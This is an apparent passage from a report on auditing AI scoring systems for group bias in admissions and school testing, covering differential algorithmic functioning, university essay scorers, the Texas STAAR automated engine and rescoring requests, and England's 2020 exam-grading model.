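The result of a DAF analysis can depend entirely on the choice of W. Suppose an admissions algorithm favors applicants who took advanced courses. Among applicants with the same school grades, 60 percent of the reference group took them, compared with 30 percent of the focal group, because many focal-group schools do not offer them. In both groups, the algorithm admits 50 percent of applicants with advanced courses and 10 percent of those without.

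| Justified attribute | Reference group admitted | Focal group admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 34% | 22% |
| Grades and courses: took advanced courses | 50% | 50% |
| Grades and courses: took none | 10% | 10% |

The algorithm has DAF if grades are the only justified attribute, but not if advanced courses are also justified. Statistical tests cannot determine which analysis is right. Advanced courses may show that an applicant is prepared, but it is hard to justify rejecting people for not taking courses their school never offered. A compromise is to use the share of their school's advanced courses that each applicant took.

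Suk and Han say that subject experts should choose W, but they allow auditors to consider variables that improve the prediction of decisions when expert knowledge is limited. This is risky in an audit because a biased algorithm's decisions may depend heavily on an unjustified variable, such as an applicant's postal code, and adding that variable to W would hide the bias. If W contains everything the algorithm uses except group membership, the algorithm will show no DAF, however it uses that information.

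Errors in W can also make an algorithm appear to have DAF even if it admits people strictly by ability. Suppose the auditor matches applicants on a single test score. Among applicants with the same score, those from the lower-scoring group have lower average ability, by Kelley's formula, so the algorithm will admit fewer of them. This could account for some of the DAF in the kindergarten example, since the algorithm's 60 variables may have contained information about ability that the six tests missed. Bias in W can instead make unfair rejections look justified, as when an AI scorer marks down a dialect and the auditor matches applicants on its scores.

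### Intersecting groups

DAF analysis can also test for bias at the intersections of groups. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (2024), Suk and Han define interactive DAF. Interactive DAF exists if, at the same level of W, the gap between groups on one characteristic depends on another characteristic.

One example is an algorithm that recommends Colombian students for cash payments to support their schooling. The justified attribute was a poverty index.

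| | Number of students | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Boys of typical age for their grade | 1,443 | 74.7% |
| Boys older than typical | 437 | 75.3% |
| Girls of typical age for their grade | 1,603 | 73.9% |
| Girls older than typical | 389 | 59.4% |

With the age groups combined, the rates are about 75 percent for boys and 71 percent for girls, but older boys and older girls differ by 16 points. The poorest students had similar chances in all four groups. As the index rose, older girls' chances fell rapidly, while the other groups' chances stayed fairly stable.

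Detecting such patterns takes large samples. In Suk and Han's simulations, logistic regression detected a moderate interaction 80 percent of the time with 500 people in each of four subgroups, and 98 percent of the time with 1,000. An alternative method that shrinks small effects to zero detected it less than half the time with 500 per subgroup. In a second analysis of the kindergarten data, with fewer than 700 each of Black boys and Black girls, the two methods gave different results on whether race and gender interacted. A single university may need to combine several years of data to test for an interaction, because some subgroups may have too few applicants in one year.

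### Missing outcomes

DAF analysis covers everyone who applied, but tests of prediction cover only those who enrolled. In the earlier example of the two AI systems, the university would know that 840 of its 1,050 admitted reference-group students succeeded, but not how many of the 950 it rejected would have. The true positive rate could be anything from .47, if all the rejected students would have succeeded, to 1.00, if none would have. Of the three rules based on success, only Linn's can be checked directly.

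Selection also weakens correlations. If scores correlate .50 with later grades among all applicants and the university admits the top half by score, the correlation among admitted students will be about .33. A vendor's score may therefore look less useful than it is. If the university selects on the score alone and the relationship is linear, the regression line does not change, so Cleary's test still works.

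A regression fitted to admitted students can mislead if the university also selected them using information missing from the regression. Suppose that, in both groups, half of the applicants who scored 4 have strong recommendations and would average 3.2 at university, while the other half would average 2.8. The university admits all the reference-group applicants with a 4 but only the focal-group applicants with a 4 and strong recommendations. The admitted students then average 3.0 in the reference group and 3.2 in the focal group, so the score seems to underpredict focal-group grades, although it predicts equally well for both groups among all applicants. Including the recommendations in the regression would correct this, if the university recorded them.

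Students who withdraw before getting grades cause a similar problem. If weaker students withdraw more often in one group than in another, the grades of those who remain will make the original predictions for that group look too low. The auditor should therefore count withdrawal as a separate outcome.

The most direct way to learn how rejected applicants would have performed is to admit a random sample of those just below the cutoff. This gives information only about applicants near the cutoff, and the university has to be willing to support students it would otherwise have rejected. It can also track how rejected applicants do at other universities, but grades there may not be comparable.

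### Biased grades

Even complete outcome data may be unfair. If professors grade focal-group students 0.2 points lower than others for the same work, a fair score will overpredict their grades by 0.2 points. This overprediction looks the same as the kind caused by measurement error. An AI system trained on those grades will reproduce the bias and can still pass Cleary's test.

Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, propose comparing two sets of decisions without assuming that either is correct. Differential parity holds if the difference between the two sets is unrelated to group. If an AI system rates focal-group applicants one point lower than the admissions committee does and rates everyone else the same, it is harsher toward the focal group than the committee is. The comparison does not show which of them is fair. Compressed ratings can also look like bias in this comparison,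 as they can with the standardized mean difference.

To check the grades themselves, the auditor can use work that professors marked without knowing who wrote it. The auditor can also compare students within the same course, since some departments grade more severely. Graduation and performance in later courses provide further evidence, though both can also reflect how the university treats its students. If a group's grades fall short of the predictions in ordinary coursework but not in anonymously marked exams, biased grading becomes a more likely explanation. But exams and coursework test different skills, so the auditor should have new raters mark some of the coursework anonymously before drawing that conclusion.

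## What is known about AI systems used in admissions

The most thorough public audit of an admissions scorer concerns a research prototype. The two best-documented systems that universities have used on real applicants, at the University of Texas at Austin and Virginia Tech, appear to have no published group comparisons. However, both universities have collected most of the data an auditor would need.

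### Rating personal qualities from essays

In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), Lira, Gardner and colleagues trained language models to detect seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and prosocial purpose (wanting to help others). They used 309,594 applications from 2008–09, submitted through the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share. Each included an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers marked which qualities they saw in 3,131 of the essays. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, for each quality and type of rater.

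The AI scores correlated .74 on average with the research assistants' ratings and .62 with the admissions officers'. The officers often disagreed with one another. Their reliability was .60 for prosocial purpose but only .15 for goal pursuit.

The researchers compared these correlations across demographic groups. After correction for multiple testing, 13 percent of comparisons for research assistants and 9 percent for officers showed a difference, and about half of the differences favored the disadvantaged group. But a constant penalty against a group would not change the correlations, so this method cannot detect one.

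The average scores are more informative. In the 306,463 essays that nobody had rated, the typical gap between groups was about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardized test scores. Comparing averages only tests whether scores are independent of group membership, so it does not rule out bias. The one notable gap was in prosocial purpose, where women scored 0.26 standard deviations above men in the rated essays. The research assistants' ratings imply a gap of about the same size, so the model probably did not create it.

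Two officers rated every essay in the training set, so the data would allow a test of separation that corrects for rater error. Lira and colleagues report no such test, and the correction would be very imprecise with reliabilities as low as .15.

The AI scores predicted graduation only weakly, about as well as the human ratings did. Given one student who graduated within six years and one who did not, the seven scores together would rank the graduate higher 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers found no group differences in slopes, meaning how strongly the scores predicted graduation, but the intercepts differed. Among students with the same scores, activities and family background, women's odds of graduating were 1.4 times men's, and Black students' odds were about three quarters of white students'. A formula without group labels would therefore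 tend to underpredict graduation for women and overpredict it for Black students.

Nobody used the scores from Lira and colleagues' model to admit or reject applicants, so there were no selection decisions to audit. Lira and colleagues recommend that AI supplement human judgment, partly because their model gave a very high score for prosocial purpose to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter. Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (2023) described the model as a long way from use in admissions.

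### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

GRADE scored applicants to the university's doctoral program in computer science from 2013 to 2019. The developers' paper, *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013), describes a logistic regression trained on the admissions committee's decisions about 1,467 earlier applicants. The model estimated each new applicant's chance of admission and converted that estimate to a score from 0 to 5. Its features included grades, test scores, research area and the words in recommendation letters. One of the strongest features was how often the committee had admitted people from the applicant's previous university. GRADE did not use statements of purpose because including them had not improved the predictions.

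In 2013, the committee had to fully review only the 148 of 588 applicants to whom GRADE gave middling scores. For the 27 likely admits and 413 likely rejects, a reviewer could just check the score against the file, which took about a fifth as long as a full review.

GRADE's predictions matched 87.1 percent of the committee's decisions in 2013. Rejecting everyone would have matched 84.4 percent, so GRADE agreed with the committee on only about 16 more applicants. Even that improvement is doubtful evidence of accuracy, because the reviewers saw the scores before they decided. If a low score led a reviewer to dismiss a good applicant, the rejection would count as a correct prediction. Reviewers did not see the scores in a 2012 trial, but the published accuracy figures are for 2013.

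When Waters and Miikkulainen gave the model gender, ethnicity and national origin as additional features, all three got zero weight. They concluded that the committee's decisions were based on academic merit, but a zero weight is weak evidence of that. Their regression penalizes nonzero weights, so a feature gets zero weight if it adds little to what the others provide. This happened to 369 of the 427 features. For example, if the committee had been reluctant to admit graduates of women's colleges, those colleges' low admission rates would already have lowered their graduates' scores, and gender might have added almost nothing.

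The university could have checked for differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) by comparing GRADE's scores for men and women with equally strong research records. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, was quoted in Inside Higher Ed expressing surprise that nobody seemed to have compared scores across groups. Waters and Miikkulainen also did not test whether GRADE's scores predicted success in the program.

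The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but announced this only in December, after critics attacked the system on Twitter. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), the department first cited the potential for bias, and the university later said the system had become difficult to maintain. Neither mentioned an audit in its explanation. Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as the developers could measure, GRADE had not added bias, but a system that copied all of the committee's biases could also meet that standard.

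### Virginia Tech's essay reader

In fall 2025, Virginia Tech began using an LLM to score the four short essays in each application. Louis Hickman, who coauthored Lira and colleagues' study and Tay and colleagues' framework for machine-learning bias, leads the research team. The model's training material included past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric, according to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025).

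Virginia Tech used to have two people score each application essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Its *FAQs* (2025) describe a new process in which one person and an AI system score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university says that the AI only confirms the human score and that people make all admission decisions.

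The two-point rule will catch large errors more reliably than small ones. Suppose the differences between AI and human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the AI takes one point off every focal-group essay. A second person would then read about 28 percent of focal-group essays, compared with 18 percent of reference-group essays. The other 72 percent of focal-group essays would keep an AI score that is too low. This would hurt applicants if the university averages the two scores, but not if it uses the AI score only to decide which essays get another reading. It is unclear from the university's public descriptions which it does.

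Virginia Tech (2025) announced that its researchers had "rigorously tested" the model for accuracy and fairness and would continue to evaluate outcomes. The announcement gives no figures, and the university does not appear to have published a fairness study or results from the first admissions cycle. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which groups the researchers compared or how they defined fairness.

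The university has unusually good data for an audit. Its 57,622 applicants for fall 2025 wrote about 230,000 essays, and two people scored each one. Researchers could have the AI score a sample of essays outside its training data, then run the structural equation test for each group. Later essays are less useful because they get a second human score only when the AI and human scores differ widely. To keep monitoring the system, the university would also have to send a random sample of essays to a second person. Tests of prediction will take longer because the first students admitted under the new process started in fall 2026.

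### Other universities

Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions offices across the United States are turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts. Nobody seems to know how many offices do this, and an official of the National Association for College Admission Counseling said the practice was too new to measure.

The systems that Gecker describes would need different audits. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI to produce "data points" about essays and transcripts, and its student newspaper reported that the AI evaluated grammar and writing style. An auditor could test those ratings by rewriting essays in other dialects. Caltech introduced a chatbot that interviews applicants about their research projects on video for faculty to review. An auditor would first check whether the chatbot recognizes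 speech equally well in all accents.

Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. The summaries contain no score to analyze, but an auditor could give admissions officers the same files with and without summaries and see whether the summaries change decisions more for some groups than for others.

Experiments with synthetic applicants are a poor substitute for such audits. *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’* (2025) tested four open-weight LLMs on admission decisions for 30,000 synthetic applicants. The models consistently favored applicants of low socioeconomic status, even after the researchers controlled for academic performance. A model trained on one university's essays and human scores could easily behave differently.

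### Applicants who write with AI

An essay score is useful only if the essay shows something about the applicant. Essays written with AI may show less, and some groups use AI more than others.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy that forbids the use of AI. They checked the essays with GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. In 2025, 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly AI-written. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it produced more false alarms for international applicants. Essay quality also rose after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar,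 style and clarity.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analyzed 81,663 applications to a selective engineering school and used fee waivers to identify low-income applicants. They classified 23 percent of low-income applicants and 19 percent of others as heavy users of AI in 2023–24. In 2020, low-income applicants wrote with shorter words and simpler sentences than others, but by 2024 the two groups' essays were much more alike.

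AI may make application essays sound more like those of privileged applicants. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a model trained to predict parents' education from essays classified 74 to 90 percent of LLM-written essays as written by students with college-educated parents. Only about half of the real applicants had college-educated parents.

These differences can make an essay score measure writing ability less well in one group than in another. Suppose applicants who write alone have an expected score equal to their writing ability on a six-point scale, while those who use AI have an expected score of 3 + 0.3 × ability. Suppose also that 70 percent of international applicants and 40 percent of domestic applicants use AI, whatever their ability.

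| Writing ability | Score without AI | Score with AI | International average | Domestic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.65 | 4.80 |

Weak international writers score 0.27 points above equally weak domestic writers, while strong international writers score 0.15 points below equally strong domestic writers. Measurement invariance fails because the essay score rises by 0.51 points per point of ability among international applicants, compared with 0.72 among domestic applicants. An auditor could look for this difference by comparing essay scores with scores from a supervised writing test. Comparing AI scores with human scores would not reveal it, since the human raters read the same AI-written text. If the correlation between essay and test scores has fallen since 2022, and has fallen further among international applicants, AI use is a likely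 reason.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the essays are meant to measure. If the university wants to know what applicants have done and why they are applying, help with English may make the essays a better measure of both.

Human readers may also penalize essays that they suspect are AI-written. Isley and colleagues controlled for hundreds of applicant characteristics and found that each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower. For the typical AI user, who submitted more than two such essays, the difference was about 3.5 points, or 6 points after also controlling for essay quality. The program did not use detection software, but in an experiment its admissions officers recognized AI writing better than chance and gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even when an LLM had rated the essays equally good.

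Lee and colleagues found a larger penalty for AI use among low-income applicants. At the threshold for heavy AI use, low-income applicants had odds of admission about 22 percent lower than similar applicants who did not use AI. For other applicants, the odds were 11 percent lower. Neither study can rule out unmeasured differences between people who use AI and people who don't. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* found no significant relationship between AI use and interviews or acceptance at one medical school. But that analysis covered only 815 applicants, and its margin of error for interviews includes a large penalty.

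An AI scorer trained on recent human scores may learn to mark down phrasing that readers suspect came from AI, even in essays by people who wrote every word themselves. A scorer trained on essays from before ChatGPT could instead give higher scores for polish that no longer indicates skill.

### Missing evidence and who holds the data

The table shows what the developers have published about groups for the three best-documented systems.

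| System | Measurement | Prediction | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-quality scores | Group averages and correlations with human ratings, without correction for rater error | Graduation, with slopes compared across groups | None; no college used the scores |
| GRADE | None | None | Only the zero weights for gender, ethnicity and national origin |
| Virginia Tech's essay reader | A statement that researchers tested fairness, without figures | None | None |

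The universities hold most of the missing evidence, which consists of applications, scores, decisions and admitted students' later grades. Some researchers also have large collections of applications. Georgetown University's *Creativity in Admissions* describes one with more than 450,000 application packages from various colleges, including essays, demographic information and test scores. Researchers could use such a collection to test a new scorer on many groups, but it would not show how a particular university's system had scored its own applicants.

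Auditors may still have access to group labels after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in admissions. The program that Isley and colleagues studied, for example, now hides applicants' race from admissions officers but still collects it for administrative purposes. Universities could get the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from the National Student Clearinghouse, the national database that Lira and colleagues used for graduation data.

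Admissions systems can be audited without publishing application files, which universities have good reason to keep private. An outside auditor could write the analysis code, have the university run it on its own computers, and release only the results for each group.

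## Examining the consequences of using the scores

Schools use scores to assign tutoring and admit applicants, and states use them to rate schools. These decisions can do harm even when the scores are accurate. Test specialists agree that somebody should study such effects, but since the 1980s they have disagreed about whether the effects should count in judging a test's validity.

### The dispute over consequential validity

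In a 1989 chapter titled *Validity*, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, made the best-known case for including consequences in judgments of validity. He defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Bad effects matter partly because they can reveal faults in the measurement. If many able students with dyslexia end up in remedial classes because of their scores on a writing test, an investigator may discover that the test mostly measures spelling. In Messick's view, a harm counts against validity if it arises because the test measures something it shouldn't or leaves out something it should measure, so not every bad outcome makes a test invalid.

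For Kane, as described earlier, bad effects can make a use of the scores unacceptable even if the scores mean what they should.

In a 1997 article, W. James Popham replied to Messick's followers that consequential validity was the "right concern" but the "wrong concept." He wanted test developers and users to study the effects of testing, but under another name. If a test correctly shows that many children cannot read and a school board responds foolishly, the scores are still correct, and calling the test invalid would mislead people about what went wrong.

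In *Defining and Distinguishing Validity* (2012), Gregory Cizek argued that the meaning of a score and the justification for using it need different kinds of evidence, which can't sensibly be combined into one verdict. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden took the narrowest view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), where a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By that definition, harmful use doesn't make a test invalid, so a bathroom scale used to bully someone is still a valid measure of weight.

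### An accurate scorer that narrows teaching

Suppose a state's AI scorer gives every essay the score that fair and careful raters would give it, and the state rates schools on the results. Teachers notice that essays with five paragraphs, three reasons and many transitions do well. They drill that pattern from January to April, and their students write little else.

Popham and Cizek would call the scores valid and the rating policy harmful. This diagnosis is useful because a better scorer would not help. Messick would ask why the pattern works so well. If the test is one short timed essay, it leaves out much of what writing involves. Teachers who drill for it are responding to that omission, so the harm comes partly from the test.

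Drilling can also change what later scores mean. At first, a student who scored 5 could usually also write a good letter or report. After two years of drilling, some students who score 5 may be able to produce only the pattern. The score still describes the essay correctly but overstates the student's writing ability. This is a problem even by Borsboom's definition, because practice with the pattern now causes differences in scores that writing ability used to cause. An auditor could check for this by setting an unfamiliar writing task every year and seeing whether students with the same test score do worse on it over time.

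The two sides therefore disagree less about this case than about the word "validity." The best argument for Messick's broad definition is that nobody may study a test's effects if developers answer only for accuracy and schools assume that a valid test is safe to use. Cizek and his colleagues found that published validation research rarely included evidence on consequences. Cizek took this as a sign that the broad definition does not work in practice, but it also shows how easily researchers neglect consequences. An auditor can satisfy both sides by reporting on accuracy and effects separately and naming who is responsible for acting on each.

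### Listing effects and finding their causes

Before looking at any data, the auditor should list the intended and unintended effects and choose an indicator and a comparison for each. A state that uses an AI essay scorer might begin with these effects.

| Effect | Indicator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs and faster results (intended) | Cost per test; days until schools get scores | The same test with human scoring |
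| Tutoring improves weak writing (intended) | Writing quality a year later | Students just above the cutoff for tutoring |
| Lessons become formulaic (unintended) | Share of class assignments that follow the test's pattern | Classes that take a human-scored test |
| Some groups' scoring mistakes go uncorrected (unintended) | Share of underscored essays that get a higher score on appeal | The same share in other groups |

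Improvement after tutoring can be a misleading indicator, because weak writers might have improved anyway. Students just below the cutoff score for tutoring are a better test, because they are nearly the same as those just above it, who get no tutoring. A later difference between the two groups is probably due to the tutoring.

When an auditor finds a harm, the next step is to ask whether it would remain if every score were correct. The 2014 *Standards* similarly call for investigating whether unintended consequences come from a flaw in the test. Suppose that AI scores send 1,000 second-language students to tutoring, and that careful human scoring would have sent only 900 of them. Scoring errors sent the other 100. If the tutoring replaces science lessons, all 1,000 miss science, and correct scores would prevent only a tenth of that loss. The state would have to change its tutoring policy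 to prevent the rest.

### Effects on teaching and writing

Formulaic teaching is older than AI scoring. For *The Testing Trap* (2002), George Hillocks interviewed teachers and administrators in five states with human-scored writing assessments. In Illinois and Texas, the five-paragraph essay dominated writing lessons. Kentucky assessed portfolios of students' work, and teachers there taught a wider range of writing. The task and the stakes may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine does the scoring.

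An AI scorer could make the problem worse by rewarding features that are easy to count. Aull summarizes the writing researcher Les Perelman's argument that students can game automated scorers by using long words and transitions such as "however," and by avoiding sentence fragments and sentences that begin with "and." Perelman and a group of students also built a program that generated nonsense essays, and commercial systems gave some of them high scores. This shows that coaching students for such scorers could work, but it doesn't show that teachers do it.

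Evidence from ordinary classes is more favorable. Wilson and Czik (2016) compared eighth-grade English classes that got feedback from both the teacher and PEG with classes that got feedback only from the teacher. Teachers in the PEG classes devoted a larger share of their comments to higher-level writing skills, and their students became more persistent writers, but the students' final drafts were no better. The PEG scores had no effect on school ratings, so the teachers had little reason to drill students for them.

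No published study appears to have isolated how teaching changes when a high-stakes test switches from human to AI scoring. In Texas, the switch followed a redesign that added written questions to the state tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes. A Houston English teacher interviewed in Lileana Pearson's *TEA releases latest round of scores showing mixed results in Houston area* (2026) complained that the test narrows the writing that schools teach, but was criticizing the test, not the AI.

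Texas offers a better comparison because people score every written answer on the Spanish version of its tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Researchers could collect writing assignments from before and after the switch to automated scoring and see whether they changed more in classes that take the English version. The two kinds of class differ in other ways, so the result would be suggestive at best.

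### The automated engine in Texas

Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency said that scoring essays by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). That is about $5 or $6 for each student who took a reading test in spring 2026.

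STAAR scores play a central role in the A–F rating that every Texas public school receives (Texas Public Radio, *STAAR scores are out*, 2026). After several years of poor ratings, the state can replace a district's elected school board. A couple of points can also determine whether a student graduates or has to attend remedial lessons.

The first complaints were about zeros. The teachers' union Texas AFT reported in *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be* that about 8 in 10 written answers on the English II exam got a zero in the first round with the engine, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The agency replied that many students who take the exam in the fall are retaking it after a low score. The Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that 45 to 50 percent of students were getting zeros, which the agency attributed to a new rubric.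 These comparisons can't show whether the engine caused the zeros, because the students or the rubric changed along with the scorer.

The Texas Education Agency's random sample from spring 2024 allows a fairer comparison because people scored the same answers as the engine. For every student group and type of question, the engine's average score was between 0.03 standard deviations below the human average and 0.05 above it. These small differences are reassuring for the sampled answers, though averages can hide bias in the ways described earlier.

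The comparison does not cover essays that got an automatic zero. The engine gives an essay a zero, with no human check, if it has eight words or fewer, if at least 80 percent of it exactly matches the passage or the question, or if it is mostly in Spanish. These and a few similar rules applied to about 320,000 essays in spring 2024 (about 10 percent of the total), and to nearly 16 percent of third graders' essays. Most of these zeros may be correct, since a person would also give a blank page a zero. But students who are still learning English may copy more of the passage than other students, and the state's report does not break down automatic zeros by group.

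### Rescoring requests

School districts can ask for a person to rescore a test, and many more now do. The 2025 results in the table come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, published while the state was still reviewing requests.

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
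| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | Over 13,300 | 21% |

Of the scores that went up in 2026, the computer had assigned 58 percent and people had assigned 42 percent. Whether this is evidence against the engine depends on how many of the disputed scores each had assigned. If we count each request as one score, the possibilities include these.

| Share of disputed scores that came from the computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
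|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row uses the engine's share of all written answers in spring 2024. If the disputed scores had the same mix, human scores were almost twice as likely as engine scores to go up. Even that would not prove that people score less accurately than the engine, because the state sends them the answers that are hardest for the engine to score. Borderline answers are more likely to get a different score the second time, whoever scored them first.

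The requests are also not a random sample, because districts choose tests that they think deserve more points. The state does not lower scores on review, so the results can only make the original scoring look too severe. Some scores would go up even if the engine were unbiased. In the 2024 sample, the engine and the human raters disagreed on the ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6, for about 46 percent of essays. The engine's scores were too high about as often as too low, so rescoring a random selection of engine-scored essays would raise the ideas score for roughly one in five. Ordinary disagreement could therefore account for the 21 percent of requests that succeeded in 2026.

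A researcher quoted in Seamon's *Making the Grade* (2026) similarly called earlier rescoring results a concern but not decisive evidence. Those results provide no evidence about group bias because the published totals do not include the students' groups.

### What Texas could publish

The state could begin by publishing how many rescoring requests are made and how many succeed, broken down by first scorer, question type and student group. These figures would show who benefits from rescoring, but they would not test for bias, because districts choose which tests to submit.

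The state could test for bias by running the structural equation test on the double-scored essays in its random sample, without releasing any essays. It could also have people rescore a random sample of the automatic zeros, and publish how often each group gets these zeros and how often they are wrong.

A bill in the Texas Legislature (2025) proposed that an independent evaluator certify that the scoring method "does not demonstrate any measurable bias" against listed groups of students. Requiring an independent evaluator is a good idea, but the standard is badly chosen. The 2024 sample contains about 8,000 essays per question by students who are still learning English. With that many essays, an evaluator could detect a difference of little more than 0.01 standard deviations, which would hardly affect anyone. An evaluator with a small sample might find nothing and certify a much worse scorer.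 A better standard would set a maximum gap and require a sample large enough to detect it.

### Who gets a human review

Appeals can correct mistakes, but they can also make unequal treatment worse. Suppose two groups have 10,000 students each, and the engine underscores 500 in the first and 1,000 in the second. The first group's districts appeal often and get 200 of those scores corrected, while the second group's districts get only 50 corrected. The first group has four times as many successful appeals, although the engine underscored twice as many students in the second. After the appeals, 300 students in the first group and 950 in the second still have scores that are too low, so the second group's error rate has risen from twice the first group's to more than three times.

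Access to rescoring in Texas depends heavily on the district. A parent can raise a concern, but only the district's testing staff can file a request. The district pays $50 per test if the score does not change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of Menchaca's reporting. At the 2026 success rate, a district pays about $190 for every score that goes up. Arlington's school district paid more than $200,000 for rescoring, according to The Dallas Express. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that a quarter of the district's early results in grades 3 to 8 improved, but that a problem at the state agency kept the new scores out of the school ratings.

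In 2026, more than 250 of the roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks counted by The Texas Tribune made requests. Nearly 90 percent of those that made requests had at least one score go up, but that can happen even when most requests fail. With a 21 percent success rate, a district that submits ten tests has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

Districts also have reasons to request rescoring for some students and not others. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34 percent came back with a higher score. The district estimated that rescoring had helped five schools get better ratings. North East, a district in San Antonio, made no requests after concluding that they would not help its scores or ratings. A district that decides on this basis has little reason to spend $50 on a student who is far below the next performance level, even if the student's essay deserved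 more points.

Automatic review avoids some of these problems. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has rescored essays whenever a student is within one point of the next performance level, without the district having to ask or pay. However, the rule helps only with small errors. If a scoring error takes two points from a student who should have just reached the next level, the student will be two points short and get no automatic review.

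The state has also shown that it can check exams for all students. In a separate annual review, its experts rescored questions that the engine had not scored, which students answer with a number, a word or a phrase. The review raised the scores of about 1.7 percent of more than 1.6 million exams, or roughly 27,000. That is twice as many as the districts' requests raised, and no student's result depended on whether a district was willing to pay.

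People also review answers when the engine has low confidence in its score, but this may not protect a group that the engine consistently marks down. The engine estimates its confidence from the pattern of its own outputs, so it can have high confidence in wrong scores for answers in a dialect if nothing in that pattern looks unusual. The agency could check this by reporting how often each group's answers go to a person, and how large the engine's errors are among those that don't.

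### England's exam grades in 2020

England's experience in 2020 shows that a system can pass checks for group differences and still treat individuals unacceptably. The government canceled school exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, replaced them with a statistical model that did not evaluate students' work.

For each subject, schools sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students from best to worst. The model calculated how many of each grade the school should receive, based on its results in recent years and on how this year's students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in rank order. If 1 in 20 chemistry students at a school had failed in the past, and this year's class of 20 had done about as well in earlier exams as past classes, the student ranked last would fail, even if the teachers expected a C.

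Ofqual compared the gaps in grades between groups, including those by sex, ethnicity and deprivation, with the gaps in previous years and found no evidence that the model had introduced bias. This check was easy to pass because a model that reproduces each school's past results will also reproduce most of the past gaps between groups. And if the model gives some members of a group grades that are too low and others grades that are too high, the group's average may not change.

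About 39 percent of A-level grades, which universities use for admission, were lower than the teachers' grades. The model also favored students in small classes. It had too little data for classes of about five or fewer, so those students got their teachers' grades, which tended to be higher. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points in state comprehensive schools.

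Students could not appeal against their teachers' ranking, and only schools could challenge the calculated grades. Following protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades four days after releasing them, and students got their teachers' grade if it was higher.

Both sides of the validity dispute have grounds to reject the model. Kane could object that a reasonable estimate of a school's results does not justify failing a particular student. Borsboom could object that a student's grade depended too much on how earlier students at the school had done and too little on what the student knew.

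The remedy created new problems. It raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent, and it put students with strict teachers at a disadvantage to equally good students with generous teachers.
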